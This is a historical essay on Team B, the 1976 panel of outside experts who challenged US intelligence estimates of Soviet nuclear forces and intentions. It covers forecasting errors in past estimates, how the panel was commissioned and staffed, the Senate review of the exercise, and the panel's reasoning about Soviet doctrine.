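# Team B: the 1976 outside review of American estimates of Soviet nuclear aims

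## How the United States estimated Soviet nuclear forces before 1976

Team B was a panel of specialists that in 1976 received the secret evidence behind the American government's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Its members argued that the evidence pointed to a more dangerous adversary than the estimates described, one that sought superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The historian Giordana Pulcini writes in *Breaking the ONE* that most scholars regard the episode as politicization, the bending of intelligence to serve a policy or a party. The panel's report still has readers, and the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted extracts from it in *From the Archives* (2025).

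In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B charged that the official estimates had "tended consistently to underestimate" Soviet weapons programmes. Judging this charge requires knowing what the estimates were, whether they were too high or too low, and by how much.

### The estimates and their authors

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) gives the US intelligence agencies' agreed judgement on a question and records any dissents. During the Cold War, the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA, issued these estimates. Senator Frank Church, a Democrat who was one of the harshest critics of American intelligence in 1975, still called NIEs "building blocks" of national security policy, according to Ford's *Estimative Intelligence*.

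From 1950 to 1973 the Office of National Estimates drafted the estimates. Its board consisted of intelligence professionals, retired military officers, diplomats and academics, and it shared working space with the CIA. The Office combined contributions from the other agencies, including the State Department's intelligence bureau and the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force, into a single text. An agency that could not accept a passage put its own view in a footnote. Sherman Kent, who ran the Office for most of its existence, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that the procedure was meant to produce a best agreed judgement or, failing that, "the isolation and identification of dissenting opinion". Pulcini writes that in practice the Office pushed for agreement because it believed that one answer served policymakers best.

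Estimates on the Soviet Union bore the number 11. The 11-8 series covered forces for attacking the United States, and the 11-3 series covered defences against attack. In 1974 the two series became a single yearly estimate, NIE 11-3/8, which Team B would later challenge.

The estimators had to judge both what the Soviet Union was able to do (its capabilities) and what its leaders wanted or planned to do (their intentions). They judged capabilities mostly from hard data, meaning photographs, intercepted signals and measurements. To judge intentions they needed soft data, such as writings, speeches and the reports of human sources, all of which need interpretation. A spy in Moscow, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, gave the CIA secret issues of the Soviet General Staff's journal *Military Thought*. In 1961 the estimators used them to describe a dispute among Soviet officers over whether a general war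 would be long or short. The articles revealed a dispute that satellites could not have photographed, but the estimators could not learn from them how many missiles the Soviet leadership would pay for.

### Deterrence, warheads and treaties

The main weapon in these estimates was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil. American analysts counted launchers, most of which were eventually underground silos, because satellites could photograph silos under construction.

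Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither side's leaders have a sane reason to start a nuclear war. Counterforce means striking the other side's nuclear weapons, above all the missiles in their silos. If it worked well enough, it would end mutual assured destruction, because a country that had lost its missiles could hit back only weakly.

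Multiple warheads made counterforce look more feasible. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. If two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one warhead destroys at most one silo, the attacker must fire every missile to disarm the other side. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker could in theory do this with 334 missiles and keep 666 in reserve. A former special assistant to President Eisenhower, writing in The New York Review of Books as negotiators were finishing a second arms treaty, warned that this arithmetic could tempt each side to shoot first in a crisis.

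Throw weight is the total weight of the warheads, the devices that release them and any decoys that a missile can deliver. It mattered because a missile with more throw weight can carry more or larger warheads, and the biggest Soviet missiles had a great deal of it.

Which side was ahead depended on what was counted. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM launchers in 1969 and in all long-range missiles and bombers together in 1973, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Over the same years it fell further behind in warheads, because the United States, which had stopped adding missiles, was fitting the ones it had with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). By the mid-1970s American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, Podvig notes in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008), but by then the Soviet Union had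 MIRVs too and was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year.

Arms control negotiations made these counts politically important. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger pursued détente, a relaxation of tension with Moscow through mutual concessions. Its centrepiece was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. In 1972 the talks produced an interim freeze on the number of missile launchers and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles on the reasoning that a country able to block retaliation might no longer fear it. A 1974 protocol reduced each side's allowance to one defended area with 100 launchers. Talks on a successor, SALT II, were under way when Team B met. Estimates that Moscow would settle for equality made such treaties look reasonable, so opponents of the treaties had a motive to scrutinise the estimates.

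### Errors in both directions

Garthoff, a State Department official in the 1960s, later compared the forecasts in the declassified estimates with the forces the Soviet Union built.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 fitted as tankers |
| 1954 | 850 refuelling tankers by 1959 | About 70 at most |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
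| 1954–57 | About 700 jet medium bombers by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| February 1960 | 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles | 709 at the peak |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 ICBM launchers by mid-1976 | 1,601 |
| Late 1960s | Up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers, as a possibility | Treaty limit of 100 |

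The forecasts of the 1950s were high because estimators had little information and leaned towards the worst plausible case. They thought that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only provide extra protection. This led to the belief in a "missile gap", which held that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs much faster than the United States. The belief lasted from late 1957 until 1961, when satellite photographs dispelled it. Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile. A similar belief in a "bomber gap" had collapsed by 1958, after U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet aircraft factories.

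In those same years the agencies greatly underestimated the number of Soviet bombers and missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not America. Garthoff attributes this less to missing facts than to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival's leaders think as one's own would in their place. American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons and expected Soviet planners to do the same. Soviet planners had different priorities because American and allied nuclear forces were close to their borders.

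The error that most damaged the estimators' reputation appeared in NIE 11-8-64, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, which the agencies completed in October 1964 and the State Department has since published. The Soviet Union then had about 200 ICBM launchers, and the United States was on its way to more than 1,000. The estimators doubted that Moscow "aims at matching the US" in its total of long-range missiles and bombers. They reasoned that the Americans would detect a build-up and match or exceed it, that the Soviet economy was under strain, and that a force "in the hundreds of launchers" would already deter an attack.

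All of that was reasonable, but it was wrong as a guide to Soviet policy. The number of operational launchers stayed at 209 from 1963 to 1965, then rose to nearly 700 by mid-1967, the top of the range that the agencies had forecast for 1970. Garthoff finds the estimators' reluctance hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had still decided that it needed over 1,000 ICBMs.

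Military intelligence did not foresee the size of the Soviet buildup either. In 1964 no agency dissented from the sentence about matching American numbers. The Air Force did file a higher forecast for 1970, of between 600 and 900 launchers, but the true figure was one and a half times its upper limit. Some members of Team B later voiced a suspicion that civilian analysts had habitually toned down the gloomier findings of their military colleagues. The 1964 record is evidence against this, because the Air Force's forecast was also too low.

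The agencies corrected their forecasts slowly. Each year's estimate counted existing launchers well and raised the forecast somewhat, but for several years the new forecast was still too low. The 1965 *National Intelligence Estimate* on the subject claimed high confidence only for the next few years and called figures five to ten years out "highly tentative". By October 1968, the agencies had also changed their view of the Soviet purpose, writing in *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968) that Moscow wanted to narrow and eventually overcome the American lead. In the introduction to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, a CIA historian calculates that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the decade before. The later error was a much smaller share of the force, because the force had grown so much.

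The agencies' forecasts were too low for Soviet missiles but too high for defences against missiles. The Soviet Union was building one anti-missile system, around Moscow, and a large network of other sites that analysts named after Tallinn, in Estonia. CIA experts gradually concluded that the Tallinn sites could shoot down only aircraft, according to the essay in The New York Review of Books. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own service, insisted that they could stop missiles, which led to the forecasts of thousands of launchers. The Pentagon defended MIRVs as the only sure way to overwhelm Soviet defences, and kept them after those defences failed to appear.

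The last big dispute before Team B was over the SS-9, a heavy Soviet ICBM. In 1968 American sensors tracked tests of the missile and detected three re-entry vehicles coming down together. If the Soviets could aim the three separately, the SS-9 was a counterforce weapon that threatened American silos. The Office of National Estimates judged that they could not. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the missile had MIRVs or soon would, at a time when the administration needed a threat to justify Safeguard, an anti-missile system for protecting silos. Richard Helms, then Director of Central Intelligence, stood by the main judgement but made his analysts add compromise wording, and several agencies dissented. Pulcini reports that a White House aide called the result "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". According to The New York Review of Books, the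 Office had been right about the SS-9.

Laird had complained that the habit of consensus kept rival views from policymakers, and Nixon and Kissinger distrusted the CIA. In 1973 the new Director, William Colby, abolished the Office of National Estimates and gave its work to National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or subject and each with one deputy and no staff. Colby wanted more room for dissent and closer contact with policymakers. The drawback, according to Garthoff, was that no board of colleagues now reviewed a draft as a whole, and no single officer was responsible for Soviet intentions, forces and doctrine together.

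### The Air Force dissent

Throughout this period the agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, and that disagreement had little to do with the number of launchers. At the end of the 1950s the CIA and most other agencies came to believe that Soviet leaders were hostile and ambitious but also afraid of nuclear war. In NIE 11-4-60, of December 1960, they wrote that both sides now felt deterred from deliberately starting a general war, and that Moscow thought of its long-range forces mainly as a deterrent. They still thought Soviet leaders wanted more, and would "press their advantage ruthlessly" if they gained one, though within limits of risk that they could tolerate.

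The chief of Air Force intelligence rejected this in five footnotes. He wrote that the pattern of Soviet production showed a definite intent to achieve "clear military superiority at the earliest practicable date". He added that a critical period of 24 months was beginning, in which Moscow might sense that it had the upper hand and force the United States to choose between war and retreat. A crisis did come within that period, in Cuba in October 1962, but the Soviet Union retreated because it had the weaker nuclear force.

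The Air Force nevertheless repeated the dissent in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years, by Garthoff's account. It made the same objection when the Soviet Union had a handful of ICBMs and when it had 1,600. Because the judgement stayed the same through so large a change in the facts, it must have rested mainly on a reading of Soviet character and communist doctrine. It could still be right, as in 1966, when the Air Force alone correctly held that Moscow wanted at least equal numbers. But the same suspicion had misled the Air Force badly in June 1961, when it forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, a total the Soviets did not reach until 1971.

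By the early 1970s the other agencies had moved some way in its direction. In 1969 they accepted that the Soviets would want at least rough parity, and in 1973 that they would seek a margin of numerical superiority "if they can". In the 1974 estimate, the CIA's drafters openly asked whether Moscow wanted a superiority it could use, and doubted that its leaders had decided. This time all three military services dissented. They believed the Soviets foresaw a decisive shift in the balance that would let them pursue their aims around the world with less American interference. So the argument Team B would take up was already in the official text, as a minority opinion, two years before the panel met.

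### Wohlstetter's charge and the reply

In the summer of 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, raised the matter publicly in a *Foreign Policy* article, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" He argued that the Americans had systematically underestimated Soviet deployments. Many critics of defence spending held the opposite view, that the Pentagon habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race.

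The ICBM forecasts of the 1960s support Wohlstetter's argument. The estimates of 1964, 1965 and 1966 all gave a range for the early or middle 1970s, and each time the Soviets built a larger force than the top of the range. Chance would have produced errors in both directions, so repeated misses in one direction suggest a shared mistaken premise. NIE 11-8-64 contains that premise, that a few hundred missiles would be enough.

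The reply in The New York Review of Books was that twenty years of predictions showed "quite the reverse". Its author argued that the threat had rarely turned out greater than the official worst case, and that alarmed officials had usually treated the worst case as the likely one. The record on bombers, the missile gap and anti-missile launchers supports this argument. But the author also conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the growth of the Soviet ICBM force for several years.

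A tally of correct and incorrect estimates does not settle who was right, because the result depends on which judgements are counted and when the count starts. Abbot Smith, a senior member of the old Board of National Estimates, explained the first problem in the CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*. Predicting that Soviet leaders would go on distrusting the United States was correct but earned nobody any credit, while assuming in 1958 that the Soviet alliance with China would hold was a grave error that hardly anyone at the time would have questioned. The starting date matters for the review that Team B attached to its report, on how the estimates had treated Soviet nuclear forces. It covered 1962 to 1975, and so began after the missile gap had closed in 1961.

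"Consistently" is therefore wrong as a description of the whole record. The agencies could count existing forces, and by the 1960s they did it well. Both the high and the low errors arose when they had to predict what the Soviets would build next. For that they fell back on a theory of what the Soviets needed, and the theories of 1957 and 1964 were equally poor. A critic could fairly say that the agencies needed better evidence about Soviet thinking, but it did not follow that such evidence would point to a larger threat.

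Wohlstetter's article won support inside the government. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, the new director of the DIA and later a member of Team B, formally asked the administration to deal with the shortcomings of the estimates. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that had complained about the estimates since the last months of the Johnson presidency, began to press for a rival estimate.

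## How the review was commissioned and its members chosen

On 8 August 1975 the Advisory Board met President Gerald Ford at the White House. Its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed him a letter about the estimates. Anderson (1975), in *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)*, called the latest one, NIE 11-3/8-74, "seriously misleading" and complained of a complacency that the facts did not support. He objected most to its judgement that for the next ten years Soviet leaders were extremely unlikely to think they could attack the United States and escape devastating retaliation.

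The Board found the evidence for this too thin in three areas. The estimators had averaged the best and worst cases for the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, although the data fitted either. They had assumed that American missile submarines would stay invulnerable until 1985, when nobody knew what Soviet research on finding them might produce. They had rated Soviet air defences as weak against low-flying bombers, although Soviet practice had changed around 1972.

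Anderson's main proposal was competitive analysis, in which a second group would study the most important questions separately. He also suggested that policymakers ask the agencies for their best cases both that the country faced a serious problem and that it did not. The request that reached Team B a year later asked only for the case that there was a serious problem.

Henry Kissinger, who had briefed Ford that morning, told him that the Board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit" but that the estimates could be improved. The remark appears in the notes to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

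### Colby's resistance

The White House staff turned the letter into a draft order for an independent group of officials and outsiders to write its own estimate on missile accuracy and anti-submarine warfare. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent Ford his objections on 21 November in a letter that the heads of the intelligence agencies had unanimously endorsed. Colby's letter is attached to Carver's *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals* (1975).

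Colby doubted that an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than agencies with a large research programme and their own outside consultants. He accepted that such a group could draw up sharp scenarios of what the Soviets might do, but argued that intelligence officers also had to say how likely each scenario was, a duty he thought critics tended to forget. He added that the 1975 estimate was about to appear, after the agencies had spent a full day in adversary debate on seven critical subjects, and he asked the Board to read it before deciding.

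His point about likelihood was sound, and it applies to everything Team B later wrote. His point about thoroughness was weaker, because the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s were based on thorough study and still rested on a mistaken premise. People who did not share that premise might have noticed the mistake.

The two sides met on 4 December. Howard Stoertz, the officer in charge of the estimate, did not finish his briefing because two members of the Board interrupted him when he reached missile accuracy. They were Edward Teller, the physicist known for his part in the hydrogen bomb, and John Foster, a former head of research at the Pentagon. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Teller complained that a passage on the future balance of power conveyed too little anxiety.

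Foster had a better argument. He said the evidence on accuracy could mean either that the United States had a serious problem or that it had none, so the estimators should report the worst and best cases the data allowed. George Carver, Colby's deputy for the estimates, replied that officers could not just give a policymaker two extremes. Leo Cherne, who would soon succeed Anderson as chairman, had defended the new estimate as anything but tranquil, but he sided with Teller on this point. He thought the country could not afford an "optimistic" error in nuclear matters, the same reasoning that had produced the bomber and missile gaps.

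### Bush's consent and the ground rules

Robert Galvin, who chaired the Board's committee on the estimates, told one of the officers privately after the meeting that the 1975 estimate was an excellent job. But in April 1976 he, Teller and Foster proposed the experiment again. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed to it.

Carver met Galvin in Chicago on 12 May and then drafted the terms himself for the Board to sign. He called the draft "the PFIAB Treaty", after the Board's initials. Bush wrote on Carver's covering note, "[L]et her fly!! OK." The final text, in Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, contains twelve ground rules, which the two sides had settled by June.

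Under these rules the agencies would write NIE 11-3/8-76 as usual, serving as the experiment's "A Team". The Director would choose three issues and, in consultation with Galvin's committee, a "B Team" for each. Members had to be experts with security clearances who were not working on the estimate. They would see all the evidence the agencies saw and finish their drafts at the same time. The two sides would then exchange drafts and meet to defend their use of evidence before "peers equally well versed" in the subject, without seeking a compromise. After revisions and written comments, the Director would issue the estimate in the normal way and send the rival papers to selected readers in a separate volume. A panel of senior users would then review the exercise.

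These rules were sensible, and none of them required the outsiders to favor a particular conclusion. Cherne said the purpose was to generate "possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments" from fragmentary evidence.

The subjects, however, had changed since the Board's complaints of 1975, which concerned missiles, submarines and bombers. In his letter, Cherne suggested missile accuracy, low-altitude air defence and Soviet strategic objectives, which became the subjects of the accuracy panel, the air defence panel and Team B. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's chief arms negotiator, thought the third subject was inherently a mistake. In a passage quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, he wrote that outsiders might usefully evaluate capabilities, but that an "independent" analysis of objectives could never have worked. That goes too far, since historians study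 the aims of governments all the time, but a dispute about what the Soviet leadership wanted cannot be settled by measurement, as a dispute about missile accuracy can in principle.

### The members and their views

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. His four associates were William Van Cleave, a professor who had served on the American SALT delegation; Daniel Graham, the former head of the DIA and a critic of the estimates; Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation; and John Vogt, a retired Air Force general. There were also five advisers:

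- Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow
- Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense
- Seymour Weiss, a former ambassador
- Jasper Welch, a serving Air Force general
- Paul Wolfowitz, of the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Members of the Advisory Board actively helped select the panel, and Pipes did some recruiting himself. SourceWatch's *Team B Strategic Initiatives Panel* quotes him as saying that he chose Wolfowitz because Richard Perle, a Senate aide and critic of détente, had recommended him highly.

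Six experts briefed the panel. George Keegan ran Air Force intelligence, which had dissented from the estimates for years. Andrew Marshall directed net assessment, the comparison of American and Soviet strength, at the Pentagon. Sherman Kent, of the old Office of National Estimates, had produced some of the work the panel was criticising. The others were Fritz Ermarth, Richard B. Foster and Gordon Negus.

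Pipes set out his position most fully in *Team B* (1986), where he argued that American scientists had imposed mutual assured destruction on their government and then persuaded themselves that Moscow accepted it too, while writers in Soviet military journals went on discussing how to win. He held much the same view in 1976, when he told his colleagues at a September meeting that Soviet publications often treated a third world war as inevitable.

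The minutes of that meeting and several others are in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). They show that the members disagreed about details. Graham believed that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt objected that they would rather avoid war, and wanted forces so strong that Washington would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of Europe. When Wolfowitz suggested that Moscow might be hiding an ability to fire missiles on unusually low flight paths, Welch replied that Moscow had little to gain by hiding it. He also warned the others against doing their own mirror-imaging. But they were arguing about what the Soviets would do with superior forces, and the minutes record nobody who thought that Moscow would be content with equality.

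At the first meeting, on 18 August, Pipes remarked that the Board had given the panel no fixed mandate and that this was perhaps just as well. The participants agreed that they would produce a "lawyer's brief" and that the estimates rested on unwarranted assumptions, among them that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Pipes's library of working documents was not due to be complete for another five days. Several members already knew the estimates well from their years in government, so they had some basis for this judgment, but they did not start with open minds.

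They also had little time. Pipes meant to draft the text between 17 and 24 September, about a month after that first meeting. Wolfe could give two and a half weeks, Wolfowitz two days a week and Graham one. Team B's final report, which the CIA has since released, admits that twelve weeks were "insufficient" for so much material and that the product had flaws as a result. The air defence panel's spokesmen, Charles Lerch and Jim Drake, told a joint meeting in September that there was more data than they could evaluate.

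### The mandate

Team B's report opens by defining the panel's task as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet strategic objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates indicated. If so, the panel was also to explain why the estimates had gone wrong.

The panel also acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen experienced analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. In the next sentence of its report, the panel said its members had nevertheless tried to be objective and non-partisan. The National Institute for Public Policy kept that sentence in its 2025 reprint but replaced the one about selection with an ellipsis.

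The question narrowed over sixteen months. In August 1975 Anderson wanted the best case on both sides. The 1976 ground rules called for alternatives but did not specify a direction, and on 25 August Pipes still described the task as seeing whether "a different estimate of threat is possible". By December the wording had changed from "different" to "more threatening". Given who was on the panel, this change probably made little difference to the result.

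Asking whether a good case can be made for a conclusion weakens the answer, because that is a much easier test than whether the conclusion is probably true. Fragmentary evidence will often support good cases for opposite conclusions, as Foster had said of missile accuracy. The choice of members then makes a yes even more likely.

An invented example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a president thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet threat is high, and asks a panel of known pessimists whether it is. If the threat is high, they will say yes 95% of the time. If it is low, they will still say yes 85% of the time, because they can nearly always build a good case. Out of 100 such situations, the president would hear yes in 88, made up of 28.5 in which the threat is high (30 × 0.95) and 59.5 in which it is low (70 × 0.85). After a yes, the chance that the threat is high is therefore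 28.5 divided by 88, or about 32%, barely more than the president's original estimate of 30%.

Now suppose that the panel says yes with a probability of 0.8 when the threat is high and 0.2 when it is low. It would say yes in 38 situations out of 100, and the threat would be high in 24 of those, so a yes raises the president's estimate from 30% to about 63%. This panel misses a high threat more often than the pessimists do, but its answer is far more informative because it depends on whether the threat is high.

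With these numbers, if the pessimists had said the threat was not high, the president could have lowered his estimate of the chance of a high threat from 30% to 12.5%. But an organiser who picks people for their somber view does not expect them to give that answer.

All this applies much more to the panel's verdict than to its arguments. The panel may have cited evidence that others overlooked, and readers can check that evidence no matter who cited it. Team B's arguments therefore need checking one by one, but the fact that ten distinguished people reached a gloomy conclusion should count for little.

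### The Senate committee's findings

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, investigated the exercise and published a summary of its findings, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, on 16 February 1978. The senators approved of the basic idea, writing that outside experts could improve the estimates and that the Board had been right to want them.

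They were much more critical of the execution. Team B's composition made the outcome "predetermined", which lessened the value of the experiment. The panel spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the Board and the Director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The officials who were supposed to monitor its procedures did so loosely. Leaks to the press did further damage.

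The committee also blamed the agencies for "needlessly" sending relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders. The ground rules had promised a meeting of peers, and a debate between a young analyst and a panel of generals and ambassadors is a poor way to determine whose reading of the evidence is correct. The exercise also cast the agencies as doves, though they held a broad range of views. Senator Gary Hart, who thought the review was a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, pointed out that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department.

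The committee found that the technical panels had done better than the panel on Soviet objectives. The discussions of missile accuracy and air defence involved real give-and-take, and the outsiders contributed constructively. The discussion of Soviet objectives was more controversial and settled less, probably because the participants had no shared measurements to argue over, as engineers do when they disagree about a guidance system.

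The senators wanted outside critiques to continue, but with broadly representative panels and stricter supervision. Team B had also recommended more such exercises, perhaps every two years, with new outsiders each time. But it wanted the outsiders to play "the adversary role" and report directly to the president, with no one able to revise their text.

### Moynihan's and Wallop's replies

Two members of the committee defended Team B in separate statements. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, said that the panel's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability" in a year. He saw the panel's main purpose as finding out why earlier estimates had given such a misleading picture of Soviet weapons, so he thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimators. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had been sceptical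 of the missile gap. He thought the purpose of competitive analysis was to sharpen the issues and make committees face the weak points in comfortable arguments. In his view, Team B had done this by placing Soviet weapons within a Soviet grand strategy, whereas the estimators had relied on American concepts. He added that people who disliked a panel's findings would always call it biased, and that the objective standard was how well each argument had predicted and explained events. He believed the estimates of the past dozen years had largely failed by that standard.

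The comparison with 1962 supports only part of his case. By 1962 satellite photographs had proved the sceptics right, so a panel of them would have been explaining a known mistake. In 1976 the known mistake was the low forecast of Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s, and it made sense to recruit critics to study it, but Soviet intentions were still an open question. A panel drawn in early 1961 from the officers who expected the most Soviet missiles would have argued confidently for a missile gap that did not exist.

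Moynihan also reversed the order of the mandate. The panel was to ask first whether a more threatening reading was justified, and to explain the estimators' failure only if it was. His remark about accusations of bias is not much help either, because Team B itself said that the organisers had picked its members for their views.

He was right that critics can find real faults. Early in 1977 the Director's own staff reviewed the estimates since 1960, and their draft survives as the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). The reviewers upheld the charge of mirror-imaging in important cases and agreed that the agencies had put too little effort into understanding Soviet thinking. But they found that Team B's alternative view was "asserted, not documented". One would expect roughly this from a panel of critics, who are well placed to find faults in someone else's estimate but have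 less reason to look for them in their own.

Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, attacked the committee for declining to judge whose estimate was correct. He thought it "logically impossible" to assess the quality of opposing arguments without asking which was true. He wrote that the estimates had been out of touch with reality for ten years. The estimators had said that the Soviets would not try to match American missile numbers, then that they would not exceed them by much, then that they would not seek the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Dissenting views, he complained, had been confined to little footnotes. He argued that Soviet military writers had always held that nuclear wars have winners, yet the estimators kept measuring Soviet forces by the standards of mutual assured destruction. In his view, the panel's critique leaned in one direction because the estimates had erred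 in one direction. Wallop also resented the word "predetermined", which he took as accusing the members of academic dishonesty, and he denied that Pipes had written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data.

A president reading Team B's report in December 1976 had to decide how much weight to give its conclusion before anyone knew whether it was accurate. How the organisers chose the panel therefore matters a great deal, even though accuracy is the final test of an estimate. Calling the conclusion "predetermined" does not imply dishonesty. Ten people selected because they sincerely believe something will very probably conclude it, and all of them may be honest.

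Wallop's list of errors is also uneven. The estimators wrongly doubted that Moscow would match American numbers, though no agency dissented at the time. But the agencies and Team B disagreed about whether the Soviets sought a war-winning force, so Wallop could count the estimators' view on this as a proven error only by assuming that Team B was right.

His remedy, which was better than his defence, was to have separate, competing teams of analysts, each "making the best possible case" for what the evidence seemed to indicate. Anderson had asked for something similar in August 1975. In 1976 the Board and the CIA assembled a team to argue that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates allowed, but nobody assembled one to argue that they were less threatening. The team competed against an official text that the agencies had negotiated among themselves.

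## How Team B reasoned from evidence to Soviet intentions

Team B's argument began with how American intelligence gathered information. The Soviet Union was a closed society, so human sources were scarce, and analysts suspected many of them of spreading disinformation. The estimators therefore relied mostly on hard data, which do not show what weapons are for. In its report, the panel judged that the agencies had put more effort into studying each Soviet ICBM than into asking why Moscow was building such a force.

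Estimators cannot avoid judging an adversary's purposes. Someone who counts 200 new silos has to judge whether more will follow, which depends on what the silos are for. Team B compared facts to scattered letters of an alphabet, which a reader must arrange according to some system. Estimators who do not state their view of an adversary's purposes still have one, and the panel thought they usually borrowed it from their own society. This was how the panel explained mirror-imaging, which it called "perhaps the single gravest cause" of error about Soviet objectives.

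So far the argument is sound. If nobody writes an assumption down, nobody has to defend it when new evidence arrives.

### The assumptions behind the estimates

The panel traced the estimators' outlook to American history. It argued that a commercial people sees peace as normal and expects both sides to gain from a bargain. Americans had also lived beyond the reach of strategic weapons until the first Soviet ICBMs. According to the panel, this background led estimators to believe that Soviet forces were for defence, that Moscow would slow its buildup once it had parity, that its programmes were mainly responses to American ones, and that its leaders would rather spend the money on consumers. With these beliefs, estimators could treat Soviet military doctrine as something like campaign rhetoric.

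Team B could document some of this. In 1969 the estimators put Soviet bombers and missiles aimed at Europe and Asia in a separate section, explaining that the Pentagon planned its own forces in basically the same way. The next year they dropped those weapons from the series of estimates. Soviet commanders did not divide their forces this way, and had made sure that a significant part of their ICBM force could hit Europe and China as well as the United States. In a 1972 estimate, the drafters wrote that Moscow had concluded that clear superiority was "not now feasible". The panel complained that they gave no evidence for this there or anywhere else.

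Team B also pointed out that the estimators' reasoning could explain either a Soviet build-up or the lack of one. In a 1965 document, the estimators thought that the large American missile force was almost certainly pushing Moscow to build more ICBMs, but also that Moscow would avoid matching American numbers because doing so would set off a further arms race.

Other assumptions on the list were the panel's own inferences. It admitted that the estimators never stated the view that war was an unmitigated evil and the military a burden on society, but it insisted that this view "unmistakably" lay beneath their judgements. Analysts cannot easily disprove a claim that they hold a view they never stated. The fairest test would be to look for passages in which the estimators described the Soviets as approaching a problem differently from Americans, but the panel did not report looking for any.

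Team B also presented too narrow a choice. It argued that analysts must either accept that the Soviets were different and study them on their own terms, or engage in mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet motives resembled their own. But a careful study on Soviet terms could still have found that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, perhaps because of what the German invasion of 1941 had done to their country. Mirror-imaging is a flaw in reasoning that can still lead to a correct conclusion, but the panel tended to treat any resemblance between Soviet and American thinking as proof of mirror-imaging.

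### Doctrine, history and speeches

Team B proposed replacing these assumptions with a reading based on soft data. It described Soviet thinking as Clausewitzian, after Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who held that war is a continuation of politics by other means. In this account, Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as one of many tools for persuading and coercing, along with conventional armies, trade, foreign communist parties and control over the West's oil. They compared the total strength of the two camps, including morale and social cohesion, and called this the "correlation of forces". Their doctrine was to be patient while the correlation was unfavourable and to press hard when it became favourable.

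Graham had arrived at this description by the panel's first meeting. According to the minutes in the CIA's files, he said there that he was studying whether the Soviet attitude was still Clausewitzian and that he thought it was.

The panel used history to argue that Russia was not a frightened country. It wrote that Russia had invaded others more than it had been invaded, and had sought its own security at the expense of its neighbours. The panel was answering a view that had respectable support. General George Brown, then the highest-ranking American officer, had written that invasion and foreign hostility had left the Soviets very anxious about their security.

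Russia did expand, and the panel was right that a state can pursue security in a way that threatens everyone around it. But the panel explained the Soviet Union's offensive outlook partly by fears, including the trauma of 1941, when a surprise attack almost cost the country the war, and the regime's worry that its own people would defect in a long defensive campaign. This matters because a government that arms from fear may respond to reassurance, while one that arms for conquest will exploit it. Russia's conquest of weaker neighbours in earlier centuries is also poor evidence that the Soviet Union was willing to fight a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

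Team B relied most heavily on what Soviet leaders said to their own side. It argued that in an authoritarian state the leader's words take the place of laws, so communist rulers could not tell their officials things very different from what they meant without disorganising the administration. It thought anything milder they said privately to Westerners was probably an attempt to influence foreign opinion. *Recommendations of Team "B"*, a separate paper for the Advisory Board by six of the participants, including Pipes and Van Cleave, urged the agencies to give internal statements considerably more attention.

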